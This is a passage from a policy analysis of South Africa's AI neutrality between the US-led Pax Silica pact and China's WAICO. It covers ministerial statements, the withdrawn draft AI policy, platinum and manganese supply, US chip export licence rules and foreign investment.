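Southeast Asian governments faced the same choice. *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), a short summary from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, reports that Washington wanted the region in Pax Silica and Beijing wanted it in WAICO. Dylan Loh, who studies foreign policy at NTU, said that the major powers had applied such pressure before but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly". Public pressure makes compromise harder, because a government that declines after a public ultimatum appears to have taken a side, while one that quietly declines an invitation causes little offence.

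Southeast Asia was already divided by August. Singapore and the Philippines had signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement, and Thailand had signed neither. The draft letter would have stopped these countries from joining both groups. None of them was in both, so none would have had to leave one.

That could be a loss for the United States. Malaysia packages and tests chips, Vietnam is trying to build a chip industry, and Indonesia is rich in minerals. In January, Helberg had thought that Indonesia's good relations with China would probably not keep it out of Pax Silica. But the rule in the draft letter would have excluded Indonesia unless it first withdrew from WAICO, which it had helped to found.

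### Does the declaration require a choice?

The declaration does not support the demand, since it has no exclusivity clause and its signatories promise very little. A government that signed it in June could reasonably have been surprised to learn in August that signing had ruled out other memberships. The Next Web describes the letter as an attempt to close the gap left by a non-binding framework, which seems right, because officials were trying to add a condition that the founders had not written down.

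It is doubtful that the letter's objection covers WAICO. The drafters objected to initiatives that are "duplicative" and whose expectations conflict with American ones. WAICO trains officials and discusses AI governance, so it duplicates very little in a pact about supply chains. A conflict is easier to imagine. If WAICO arranged for Huawei to build a member's data centre, Washington could argue that this breached the spirit of the clause on trusted networks. But the problem would be the data centre, which the same government could order from Huawei without belonging to WAICO, as dozens of governments have done. A WAICO member could also choose an American supplier.

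The anonymous official made a better argument, about credibility. The official told Reuters that it is difficult to see how a country can present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China designed to promote a competing vision. Because the declaration leaves "trusted partners" undefined, Washington can decide that a WAICO member does not qualify. An informal group can also choose its members, and sharing details of chip security or investment screening with a government requires confidence about where the information will go.

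Washington did not apply this argument consistently, which weakens it. China had announced its plan for WAICO in July 2025, five months before the first Pax Silica summit, but American officials did not write a condition about rival groups into the declaration. In January, Helberg warned against a "purity test" for partners. The United States also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips, the type in Kazakhstan's supercomputers, to customers in China. A Kazakh official could fairly ask why attending meetings in Shanghai was a greater risk than those sales.

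The demand is therefore a policy that Washington can adopt or drop as it wishes. None of the 13 African countries in WAICO had an American invitation to join Pax Silica, but if Washington enforced the rule, each would have to leave WAICO before it could accept one. Kenya would be the first to face this choice if its minerals deal ever led to an offer of membership.

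## August 2026: South Africa's case for neutrality

Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, explained the government's position on the two groups twice in August 2026. On 5 August he gave TechCentral an interview, which van Rooyen (2026) wrote up in *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*. Reuters revealed the American draft letter on 14 August. On 20 August TechCentral published Malatsi's answers to questions about Pax Silica, and his position had not changed.

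### What Malatsi said and what he left open

Malatsi rejected the idea that South Africa must align itself with Washington or Beijing. He told TechCentral that the country "is not choosing sides" and that WAICO carried no binding commitments. He neither welcomed Pax Silica nor ruled out joining it, saying the government would consider a request to join any multilateral declaration "on its merits and through the correct diplomatic processes".

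He was less convincing about what South Africa might lose by staying outside. He pointed to the country's partnerships and to investment by global technology companies, which he took as a sign of confidence in its current strategy. Neutrality has evidently not deterred those companies so far, but they probably made most of their plans before anyone knew Washington might make its partners choose. Their investments are therefore weak evidence of how they would react if it did.

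TechCentral also asked how neutrality would protect access to advanced chips if that access depended on export licences and trusted-partner arrangements. Malatsi replied, "Neutrality allows us to approach all considerations free from geopolitical barriers." He described South Africa's attitude to its suppliers but did not address whether they would be willing to supply it. American officials decide whether to grant export licences, and Pretoria's open-mindedness does not bind them. Malatsi added that the government would keep trying to preserve access to the best available technology, but he did not say how.

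He would not say which department led on Pax Silica or whether the cabinet had discussed it. Several ministers could claim the subject, so if an American invitation arrived, the government would first have to work out who should answer it. Blade Nzimande, the science minister, travelled to Shanghai in July and thanked China for inviting South Africa to WAICO's launch, according to SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026). The foreign ministry (DIRCO) handles diplomatic approaches, and minerals and trade have their own ministers. The draft AI policy of April gave Malatsi's department the lead on AI at home, but by August that draft no longer had any standing.

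### Non-alignment is not quite neutrality

Malatsi's answers reflect a long-standing policy. When South Africa became a democracy in 1994, it committed itself to avoiding great-power rivalries and promoting the interests of the Global South, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Trade gives it another reason not to choose between the United States and China, since it has close economic ties with both and trades more with China than with any other country.

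Officials often trace the policy further back, to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where newly independent Asian and African states looked for a course between the American and Soviet blocs. Alvin Botes, a deputy minister, called the Bandung spirit "our compass" in a speech about China (Botes, *Dialogue on deepening the China–South Africa partnership*). He also described the partnership with China as "strategic, principled, and moral", warmer language than a strictly neutral government would use about China or the United States.

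In June 2026 the US ambassador, Leo Brent Bozell III, argued that South Africa's growing engagement with China and Iran was a geopolitical choice rather than neutrality, according to Eastleigh Voice's *US envoy challenges South Africa’s non-alignment as China defends Pretoria’s foreign policy*. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, responded on 25 June, the day the second Pax Silica summit opened in Washington. Its statement, *Non-alignment must not be conflated with neutrality* (2026), refused to "be pressured to take sides" and reserved the right to build relations with any country. It also said it was contradictory for Washington to criticise South Africa for engaging with Iran and China when the United States was dealing with both.

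The ministry did not explain how non-alignment differs from neutrality, and refusing to take sides could describe either. The usual distinction is that a neutral government stays out of a dispute altogether, while a non-aligned one stays out of the blocs but takes positions on particular issues. South Africa's genocide case against Israel, for example, is compatible with non-alignment but not with neutrality. Foreign minister Ronald Lamola defended the policy in similar terms in *How non-alignment shapes South Africa's foreign policy in a multipolar world* (Lamola, 2025). He wanted critics to judge it by its content, such as whether the government was consistent on international law and honest with partners about disagreements.

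Malatsi defended South Africa's position with a word that the foreign ministry had rejected eight weeks earlier. He may just have meant the same policy in plainer language. But neutrality is harder to defend than non-alignment, because a neutral country should be able to show some balance in its dealings with the two powers, while a non-aligned one only has to show that it made each decision for itself.

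South Africa also belongs to BRICS, alongside China and Russia, but BRICS members have made different choices about AI agreements. India and the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration, while Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran signed the WAICO agreement. BRICS membership did not oblige Pretoria to join WAICO and would not prevent it from joining Pax Silica.

### The argument for neutrality

Malatsi's answers were short, and he did not set out a full argument. Together with the foreign ministry's statements and the draft AI policy, they suggest something like this:

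1. South Africa depends on both American and Chinese technology and cannot replace either soon.
2. Taking one side would endanger the technology, trade and investment it gets from the other.
3. Nothing it has signed obliges it to prefer one side's suppliers.
4. While it stays uncommitted, it can compare offers and take the best from each side.
5. It should therefore work with both and judge each arrangement on its merits.

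The first premise has the best support. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) calls for plans to "reduce the country's current hardware dependence on the US and China" and cites the two countries' rivalry as context. TechCentral described this as a candid admission of weakness.

The original passage is more tentative. It first recommends partnerships with international cloud providers and the use of computing capacity abroad, partly to spare the local electricity supply. It then presents the warning about dependence as "a contrary view", which holds that foreign infrastructure puts sensitive South African data at risk. It does not say which view should prevail, but both views accept that the dependence exists and differ over what to do about it.

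South Africa's dependence on foreign technology would also be hard to reduce. Building data centres in South Africa would keep more data in the country, but as TechCentral pointed out, the hardware inside them would still have to come from abroad. Buying from third countries would be of limited help, because many of the countries that make other essential parts, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are also in Pax Silica.

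The second premise is weaker than it looks. The draft letter shows that American officials considered excluding governments that also joined Chinese initiatives, so moving closer to Beijing carries a risk. There is less evidence that moving closer to Washington does. Australia and Chile joined Pax Silica despite their trade with China, and on 19 August Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "all countries have the right to choose their cooperation partners". Beijing might be less tolerant in private, but on the public evidence, the premise is a better reason for South Africa to avoid leaning towards China than to stay out of Pax Silica.

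Malatsi's remark about WAICO supports the third premise and was correct in August because the agreement was not yet in force. South Africa's constitution generally requires both houses of parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country, so MPs should get a chance to ask what membership will involve.

The fourth premise depends on having real alternatives. SAIIA defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose your dependencies instead of having others impose them. By that standard, neutrality works well for AI models, since South African developers can download good ones from both the United States and China. It works less well for the most advanced chips, because Chinese suppliers are still behind American ones and buyers therefore have little to compare.

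### Founding member of one group, outsider to the other

South Africa helped found China's organisation and stands outside the American pact, which does not look very neutral. Some of its other technology ties also lean towards China. In 2025 Nzimande's department signed a letter of intent with Huawei to deploy advanced technology in South Africa and adapt it to local needs, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei*. He met the company again after the Shanghai conference, and he and his Chinese counterpart committed to extending their cooperation to AI and quantum science. ITWeb reported that after Malatsi led a delegation to China, the two governments agreed to advance a memorandum of understanding on AI.

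*Beyond the Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, makes the broader criticism that China sees its engagement with Africa as a zero-sum game for markets, resources and political influence, and that Pretoria is becoming part of a system that serves Chinese interests first. It accepts that this brings South Africa opportunities as well as dependencies, and refers to an American retreat from the continent.

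The simplest reply is that Pretoria cannot join Pax Silica without an invitation. China invited South Africa to WAICO's launch, but Washington has apparently made no similar offer. On this view, it is unfair to judge South Africa's neutrality by counting its memberships, and the proper test is whether it would treat similar offers from the two sides alike.

This explains well why South Africa is outside Pax Silica, but not why it joined WAICO, since the government could have asked to attend as an observer until the terms were clearer. A better explanation is that it wanted a say in the rules. According to SAIIA, South Africa argued during its G20 presidency in 2025 that developing countries should help write the rules for AI instead of only carrying out rules written by others. A founding member of a new organisation has a better chance of helping to write them than one that joins later.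 That is a respectable reason for joining, though it fits the foreign ministry's idea of non-alignment better than Malatsi's neutrality.

Nor is it certain that an American offer would have received equal treatment, since South Africa did not sign the 2022 internet declaration.

Another reply is that South Africa courts Americans too. In September Lamola told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that his government wanted to strengthen ties with the United States through trade, investment and cooperation, while keeping its non-aligned foreign policy (SAnews, *SA remains committed to strengthening ties with US*, 2026). In November Malatsi joined President Cyril Ramaphosa's delegation to Silicon Valley (Patel, *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*, 2026). The 300-member delegation spent a week meeting technology companies, investors,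 academics and AI experts (Mzekandaba, *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, 2026).

The withdrawn AI policy also borrowed from the EU's AI Act rather than from Chinese regulation, and it cited guidance from the OECD, UNESCO and the US standards agency NIST.

All this shows that South Africa is not simply aligned with China. But while its ministers have been negotiating with Chinese ministers about AI, in California they mostly talked to companies, which can build a data centre but cannot issue an export licence. Given how badly Pretoria and Washington get on, that may have been the best South Africa could do.

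### A policy that nobody has tested

TechCentral's headline on 20 August was "South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested". South Africa was not among the intended recipients of the draft American letter. No government is known to have asked it to leave WAICO, remove Chinese equipment or turn down an American product.

A real test of South Africa's neutrality might begin with a single purchase. Suppose a South African university orders a large cluster of American AI chips, and Washington will license the export only if the university removes Huawei equipment from the building. The government could accept the condition, refuse it and lose the chips, or try to negotiate. Judging the arrangement on its merits would not be enough, because accepting would improve the university's research but also let the United States decide what South Africa may buy from China.

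The lack of a test does not make the policy wrong. A country stays uncommitted partly to put off such a choice for as long as possible, perhaps until circumstances change and it no longer has to choose. Malatsi also had little to gain by announcing how he would respond to an offer that might never come. Saying yes would have weakened South Africa's bargaining position, and saying no might have ended any chance of an invitation.

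Trade has tested South Africa's non-alignment, though. Lamola rejected American demands even though the country stood to lose its AGOA preferences, which suggests that the government will accept some economic damage to keep its independence. The dispute is only a rough guide to what would happen with AI, because most of the demands concerned domestic laws, which any government would find hard to change under foreign pressure. Exporters who lose AGOA preferences can also still sell to the United States at normal tariffs, while a buyer refused a chip licence may have no other supplier.

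South Africa could also lose its neutrality gradually, without an ultimatum. In its April article, TechCentral warned that countries like South Africa might lock themselves into one side's technology before they understood the consequences. A hospital group that trains its staff on one company's cloud service, or a city that builds its network with one supplier's equipment, will find it expensive to switch later. Ralph Mupita, chief executive of the African mobile operator MTN, sees a similar danger in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. If the world splits into two sets of technical standards, smaller economies could fall further behind because equipment makers would lose some economies of scale.

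The government plans to issue guidelines and let individual sectors write their own AI strategies, according to TechCentral. This could make this kind of drift harder to notice, because each sector could make a sensible choice for itself while the country ends up relying heavily on one side.

### Judging on merits without an AI policy

Officials need criteria to judge an arrangement on its merits. A national AI policy could provide them, but South Africa does not have one. Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zambia have adopted theirs, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

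The draft that the government published on 10 April would have provided some of the criteria. It called for protecting South Africans' data when the state buys from outside suppliers. It also supported "technology neutrality", the principle that rules should not prescribe particular technologies or providers, which is unrelated to neutrality in foreign policy. Huawei and an American company could then compete for the same contract, much as Malatsi would want. But the official comparing their bids would still have to decide how much a lower price was worth if the supplier's government might one day cut off spare parts or software updates. The first 57 pages of the 86-page draft do not settle that question, and the document was presented as a "point of departure".

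The draft lasted 16 days. The government withdrew it on 26 April after the news site News24 discovered that some of the academic works in its reference list did not exist. TechCentral reported that at least six of the 67 references were false, and the editors of three journals confirmed that they had never published the articles attributed to them. Malatsi told parliament in May that someone had used generative AI irresponsibly during the drafting. In September he explained how the mistakes got through: "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026).

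The false references do not discredit the warning about dependence on the United States and China, since anyone can check who makes the hardware. SAIIA also thought that much of the draft's substance was sound. But the warning and the plan to act on it are no longer part of any official policy.

In May, Malatsi appointed an independent panel to rewrite the policy, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Its other members include Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa, and Jabu Mtsweni of the CSIR, the state research council. TechCentral describes the group's expertise as AI research, law and digital governance. Those are the right skills for fixing the first draft, but advice on dealing with the United States and China would probably have to come from elsewhere in government.

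The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The first draft was already late when it appeared, because by its own schedule the final policy was due in the financial year that ended on 31 March 2026.

| Stage | First draft | Redraft, as planned in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approves it for comment | 25 March 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment opens | 10 April 2026 | After cabinet approval; the earlier plan was January 2027 |
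| Public comment closes | 10 June 2026, had the government not withdrawn it | No date announced |
| Final policy | Planned for the 2025/26 financial year | Officially still due in 2026/27 |

In September, Malatsi gave March 2027 as the date for the new draft, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. An official confirmed at the end of October that the public would not see it before then (Whitehead (2026), *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). The official target of a final policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends on 31 March 2027, is no longer realistic. The public had 60 days to comment on the first draft. If the government allows as long again, comments on a draft approved in March will not close until May at the earliest.

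The team rewriting the policy also had a nearer deadline of 30 November, as van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. It is unclear whether the team met it, because the redraft stays confidential until the cabinet approves it. Six days before the deadline, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. The MPs' committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which would give any new rules legal force but could take much longer.

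After returning from Silicon Valley in late November, Ramaphosa gave his government 90 days to produce a separate national AI action plan covering public services, infrastructure investment, local capabilities and protection against risks. Mzekandaba points out that it is unclear how this plan will fit with the AI policy. The plan should be ready in late February 2027, so the government will probably decide what to do about AI before its cabinet has considered the policy meant to guide those decisions.

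The action plan may at least settle who is in charge. Ramaphosa wants a small team led by the Presidency, with the authority to coordinate departments and resolve obstacles between them. He did not mention Pax Silica in the announcement, but such a team would be an obvious place to send an American invitation. He intends to outline the plan's main elements in his State of the Nation Address in February.

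## What South Africa has at stake: minerals, chips and investment

Fanie van Rooyen warned in TechCentral that South Africa could lose capital, chip allocations and processing deals by staying neutral, which would make its neutrality harder to defend. He argued that Pax Silica was "steering where the investment, licensing and offtake tied to those minerals will flow". He was referring to platinum and manganese, and South Africa mines more of both than any other country.

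The warning is most plausible for mineral processing, where a public loan or a guaranteed buyer can determine whether anyone builds a plant. It is less plausible for chips, because American law currently treats South African buyers better than buyers in some signatory countries. Foreign companies have also kept investing in South African computing, although Microsoft made the largest known commitment before the pact existed.

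### Platinum, manganese and how little of them AI needs

The US Geological Survey (USGS) published its latest estimates in February 2026. *Platinum-Group Metals* (Schulte, 2026) covers platinum, palladium and four related metals found in the same ore. *Manganese* (Kim, 2026) gives manganese by metal content. Mine output is the amount companies mined in 2025, and reserves are the known deposits they could still mine at a profit.

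| Metal | South African mine output, 2025 | Share of world output | South African reserves | Share of world reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 120,000 kg | About 70% | 63 million kg for the whole platinum group | About 83% |
| Palladium | 70,000 kg | About 37% | Included above | Included above |
| Manganese | 7.6 million tonnes | 38% | 550 million tonnes | About 31% |

South Africa looks stronger in platinum-group reserves than in output, but output matters more to factories that need metal soon. At the 2025 rate of mining, the reserves would last roughly 300 years. Output fell by about 9% in 2025 because of low palladium prices, the cost of deep mining and power cuts. Russia mines more palladium than South Africa, and Australia has slightly larger manganese reserves.

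In the United States, the largest use of platinum-group metals is in catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. Chemical plants, oil refineries, glassmakers, dentists and jewellers also use them, and electronics companies put small amounts into hard disks, capacitors and some circuits. AI hardware is probably a small part of total demand, though Schulte does not separate it from other electronics.

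Ruthenium, a lesser-known metal in the group, may matter more to data centres. Its average price rose by 53% in 2025, the largest increase in the group. Schulte links the group's higher prices partly to demand for rhodium from hard disk makers, but may have meant ruthenium, which is more usually associated with hard disks.

Manganese has an even weaker connection with AI. Its main users are steelmakers, who have no satisfactory substitute for it. Smaller amounts go into batteries, fertiliser and animal feed, and Mining Weekly notes that developers are exploring manganese dioxide for new kinds of energy storage. A data centre needs manganese mostly for the steel in its building, and perhaps for its backup batteries. South Africa's 38% share therefore matters much more to steel mills than to chip factories.

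South Africa processes much of its own platinum. Between 2021 and 2024 it supplied 49% of American platinum imports, which are counted as metal rather than ore, and 37% of palladium imports. According to the industry association IPA (2026), most imports of platinum-group metals from mines are concentrates that have gone through only a first stage of refining, so some of the final refining happens abroad. Belgium, Germany and Italy supplied another 28% of American platinum imports, much of it probably refined from other countries' concentrate or from scrap.

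The United States gets most of its manganese ore from Gabon and only 24% from South Africa. South African smelters also sell it ferromanganese and silicomanganese, two alloys that steelmakers add to molten steel. South Africa provides 21% of the manganese in the main American imports of ore and alloys combined. China's demand for the ore is much greater. Polity's *Other metallic minerals South African mining's outstanding 2025 performers* (2026), citing South Africa's Minerals Council, reported that China needed record volumes of manganese, chromium and iron ore in 2025.

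### Which chips need an American licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced a new chip rule on 19 November 2026. The rule's main aim, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round limits on shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

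The rule covers powerful data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and B300, and the servers that contain them, but not ordinary laptop and phone chips. It applies to these powerful chips even when they are made in Taiwan, because American export rules extend to foreign products made with American technology. The seller has to check where the chips are going, who owns the buyer and who will use them.

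Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Washington requires a licence for destinations in three groups of countries it considers risky because of national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. The rule also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. South Africa is not one of those five, and it is not in any of the three groups in the official list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. A South African company or university should therefore not need a licence just because the chips are going to South Africa. This is an inference from the rule and the list, so a buyer would still want its supplier's lawyers to confirm it.

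It also lowers the risk, for now, that American officials will use a licence to make a South African university remove Huawei equipment, as some fear. If the university does not need a licence, officials would first have to change the rule or restrict that university.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Huawei, for example, would need a licence for a data centre in Johannesburg, as it would in Shenzhen.

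Until November, American export controls did not stop a data centre outside China from renting its chips to Chinese customers, the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now the chips' seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or embargoed countries. BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip counts for roughly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H200s, or fewer of the newest chips.

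Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that operate as one system. The embargoed countries also include the DRC and Zimbabwe, so a South African data centre serving the whole region would have to count customers from both countries towards the limit, along with its Chinese customers.

### Signing does not change the licence rules

The rule makes no exception for signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, and whether a country has signed does not reliably indicate whether its companies need a licence.

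| Country | Signed the declaration | Licence needed because of destination, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | No | No |
| Kenya | No | No |
| DRC | No | Yes |
| Brazil | No | Yes, since 19 November |
| Philippines | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes, since 19 November |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes |

Singapore is the most telling case, because Washington added it to the list eleven months after it became a founding signatory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that all five new countries carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of buyers diverting chips elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Singapore's government replied that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business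 hub’* (Ang, 2026).

The five countries do not fit the division between the American and Chinese groups either. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia helped to found WAICO, but Singapore belongs to the American pact and Thailand belongs to neither group. The official explanation, diversion, fits the five better than any theory about rewards for loyalty.

The UAE got better treatment after signing. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved it out of two restricted groups and into a favoured one. Only approved companies in the UAE get easier access to AI chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS cited the country's defence partnership with the United States, support for American security interests and promises to protect sensitive technology. A country can offer such safeguards without signing the declaration, and Singapore's experience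 suggests that signing without convincing safeguards is not enough.

Signing might still help a government get a hearing in Washington. Two days after the November announcement, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). But Singapore is an old trading and security partner of the United States, so Washington might well have talked to it anyway.

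South Africa could quickly lose its favourable position. BIS issued the November rule without first asking for public comments, and it could add another country in the same way. The best protection would probably be reliable evidence of where imported chips are and who uses them, since BIS added the last five countries because of diversion.

### The chips already in South Africa

Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs the largest known AI cluster in South Africa. Its Nvidia-powered "AI factory" in Cape Town had more than 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, by November 2026, according to Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. Demand filled Cassava's AI factories sooner than the company had expected. It is considering a second South African site, in Johannesburg, where it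 has room for a 20-megawatt installation.

A newer cluster has more advanced chips. On 26 August, six days after TechCentral's warning about chip allocations, the cloud provider Stratos Lab, the systems integrator Ecoblox and the data-centre operator Digital Parks Africa announced that they were deploying over 400 Nvidia B300s in South Africa (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). A Taiwanese manufacturer was supplying more than 50 servers. The B300 was then Nvidia's top product, and the servers were going to a campus in Centurion, near Pretoria (van Rooyen, 2026, *Nvidia's top AI chips are coming to a Centurion data centre*).

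These projects show that a company in a country outside the pact can obtain the best American chips, at least in small numbers. The two together have about 2,400, while 100,000 are planned for a single site in Kazakhstan. South Africa's lack of very large clusters may have more to do with money, power and customers than with American policy. Cassava hopes to have 40,000 GPUs across Africa by 2030, but its South African chief executive, Ziaad Suleman, told Bannier that there was no point in having them without a use for them.

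### American and Chinese money

Microsoft has made the clearest American commitment. In 2025 it announced that it would spend R5.4 billion, about $300 million, on South African cloud and AI infrastructure by the end of 2027. The amount comes from *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (Adams, 2026). Microsoft's commitment is larger than the $250 million the State Department wants for the Pax Silica Fund, which would have to serve many countries.

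| Investor | Commitment in South Africa | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Existing cloud infrastructure | Before the 2025 announcement | R20.4 billion |
| Microsoft | More cloud and AI infrastructure | Announced in 2025, due by end of 2027 | R5.4 billion |
| Amazon, Google and Oracle | Cloud regions, meaning local groups of data centres | Operating by April 2026 | Not stated |
| Huawei | Three data centres and a large part of the fibre-optic network | Operating by April 2026 | Not stated |
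| Huawei | Cloud service bundled with DeepSeek's AI models | On offer in 2025 | Reportedly over 90% cheaper in some cases |

A price cut is different from an investment, so the table cannot show which country is putting in more money. American companies have published larger figures, but Huawei's offer may matter more to a small business. At a 90% discount, a service priced at R100,000 a month would cost R10,000. Huawei's package includes rented storage and computing, along with access to DeepSeek's Chinese models. DeepSeek also gives its models away, so customers who don't want to use Huawei can run them on another company's machines.

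The South African government has also sought Chinese finance. In July 2025 Solly Malatsi's delegation asked the Export-Import Bank of China for more development funding, mainly to extend broadband to remote and poor areas, according to *South Africa, China to collab on AI research and innovation* (Mzekandaba, 2025). The department did not announce an amount. It also discussed satellite broadband with a Chinese company and said it had secured partnerships on smart devices for pupils and entrepreneurs.

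Microsoft announced its investment before the declaration existed, so it cannot show whether staying outside the pact deters investors. More recent deals are better evidence, and they do not yet suggest that investors are pulling back. Cassava is working with Graphiant, a Silicon Valley company, to sell secure networking in South Africa from the first half of 2027, according to *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). The same article values Cassava's plan for 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five African countries at $720 million.

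American money is also still going into South African metals. Mining Weekly reported in November 2026 that the American company Alcoa was on track to finish buying the South African aluminium assets of the mining group South32 in the first half of 2027. The EU, which signed the declaration, has launched a €12 billion investment push in the country, according to Intelpoint's *South Africa holds nearly 83% of global platinum group metal reserves*.

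South Africa could still be losing deals that it never hears about because organisers do not invite it. Such losses would be hard to detect, and a few announced investments cannot rule them out.

### A data-centre operator orders American chips

Suppose a South African-owned company in Johannesburg orders 1,000 Nvidia H200s and plans to rent them out.

1. The seller checks who owns the buyer. A South African parent company does not trigger a licence, while a Chinese one would. Signing the declaration would not change the owner's nationality or the rule.

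2. The seller checks the destination. South Africa is not on the list, so signing would have nothing to improve. If Washington later added South Africa on the same terms as Singapore, the operator would need a licence, but Microsoft would not. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) explains that American-owned buyers are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A signatory might find it easier to negotiate relief, but only as a matter of policy preference.

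3. The operator tells the seller who its customers will be. All 1,000 chips count for about 16 million units, so the sale would need a licence if the operator meant to rent out more than about three-quarters of them to customers from China and embargoed countries. The limit applies worldwide, including in signatory countries, so signing would not help.

4. The order joins a queue. If chips are scarce, Nvidia and the server makers decide whom to supply first. American officials could encourage them to favour signatories, and the declaration's access clause would give them a reason. There is no public example of their having done so. A large order with money behind it is likely to count for more.

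5. The operator arranges a loan and a power connection. Africa Data Centres, part of the Cassava group, estimates that 40,000 GPUs need over 100 megawatts, which implies at least 2.5 megawatts for this cluster. An American public lender might prefer a signatory, but signing would not connect the building to the grid.

6. The chips arrive, and the rule continues to apply. If the operator later rents more computing power to Chinese customers than the limit allows, it may need a licence for that change of use even though the chips never leave the building. Operators that were already above the limit on 19 November have 90 days to get one. Signing would not relax either requirement.

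The law is therefore the same for this operator whether or not South Africa signs. Signing might bring higher priority for supply, easier access to loans and a quicker hearing if the rules get worse. These advantages could help in a shortage, but nobody has yet shown that a signatory received them because it signed.

### A manganese refiner looks for a buyer and a loan

Suppose another South African company wants to build a plant that turns local ore into manganese metal. It would not need an American licence to buy the ore or build the plant. If South Africa signed Pax Silica, the company could benefit only through the decisions of officials, lenders and buyers, but those decisions matter more to a refinery than to a data centre that already has customers.

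The refiner's choice of product affects how well its plant fits the pact. The declaration encourages partnerships in mineral processing, so an official could justify supporting almost any refinery in a signatory country. But if the plant sells mostly to steelmakers, officials would struggle to present it as a priority for AI. A plant that made battery materials would be slightly easier to justify. Signing would allow South Africa to seek support for the refinery, but projects for other metals would have a stronger claim to the money.

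Next the refiner needs an offtake agreement, in which a buyer commits to purchase its future output. The United States produces no manganese ore and imports all the manganese it uses, apart from small amounts recycled in scrap. American buyers therefore have a reason to want another supplier, but they would compare its price with those of smelters in Malaysia, Australia and Norway. The US government could help the refiner compete by buying the metal or guaranteeing a minimum price. It might prefer to do that for a refiner in a signatory country, although the declaration does not oblige it to.

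A minimum price would be valuable, because the spot price of ore in China was 22% below its 2024 average in the first ten months of 2025. The refiner might keep its profit margin if its ore became cheaper along with its product, but it could not count on that. Signing the declaration would not change the market price.

With or without a contract, the refiner then needs a loan, and policy preference could make the largest difference here. A public lender can accept risks that a commercial bank would refuse, and the Pax Silica Fund, if Congress pays for it, is meant for projects of this kind. But American lenders have backed minerals projects in Kazakhstan and the DRC without waiting for either country to sign Pax Silica. South Africa's quarrel with Washington is probably a bigger obstacle than its missing signature. The refiner could also approach European or Chinese lenders, though China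 buys the most ore and might prefer to refine it at home.

The last obstacle is normal American tariffs, which are lower on ore than on finished metal. Manganese ore enters duty-free, while the duty is between 1.4% and 2.3% on ferromanganese, 3.9% on silicomanganese and 14% on unwrought manganese metal. If a refiner's product qualifies for American trade preferences, it will lose them on 1 January 2027. Signing the declaration would not reduce any of these tariffs.

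A separate minerals deal that cut the tariff or guaranteed a price would therefore be worth much more to this refiner than the declaration.

### Do the minerals give South Africa bargaining power?

Adams, a South African researcher in AI law, argues that South Africa has more leverage over AI than any other African country because it has platinum-group metals, strong sunshine for solar power and the continent's largest data-centre market, worth $2.16 billion in 2024. He puts its share of platinum-group reserves at 88%, although it is about 83% based on USGS figures. He thinks South Africa wastes this leverage by letting foreign companies build on their usual commercial terms.

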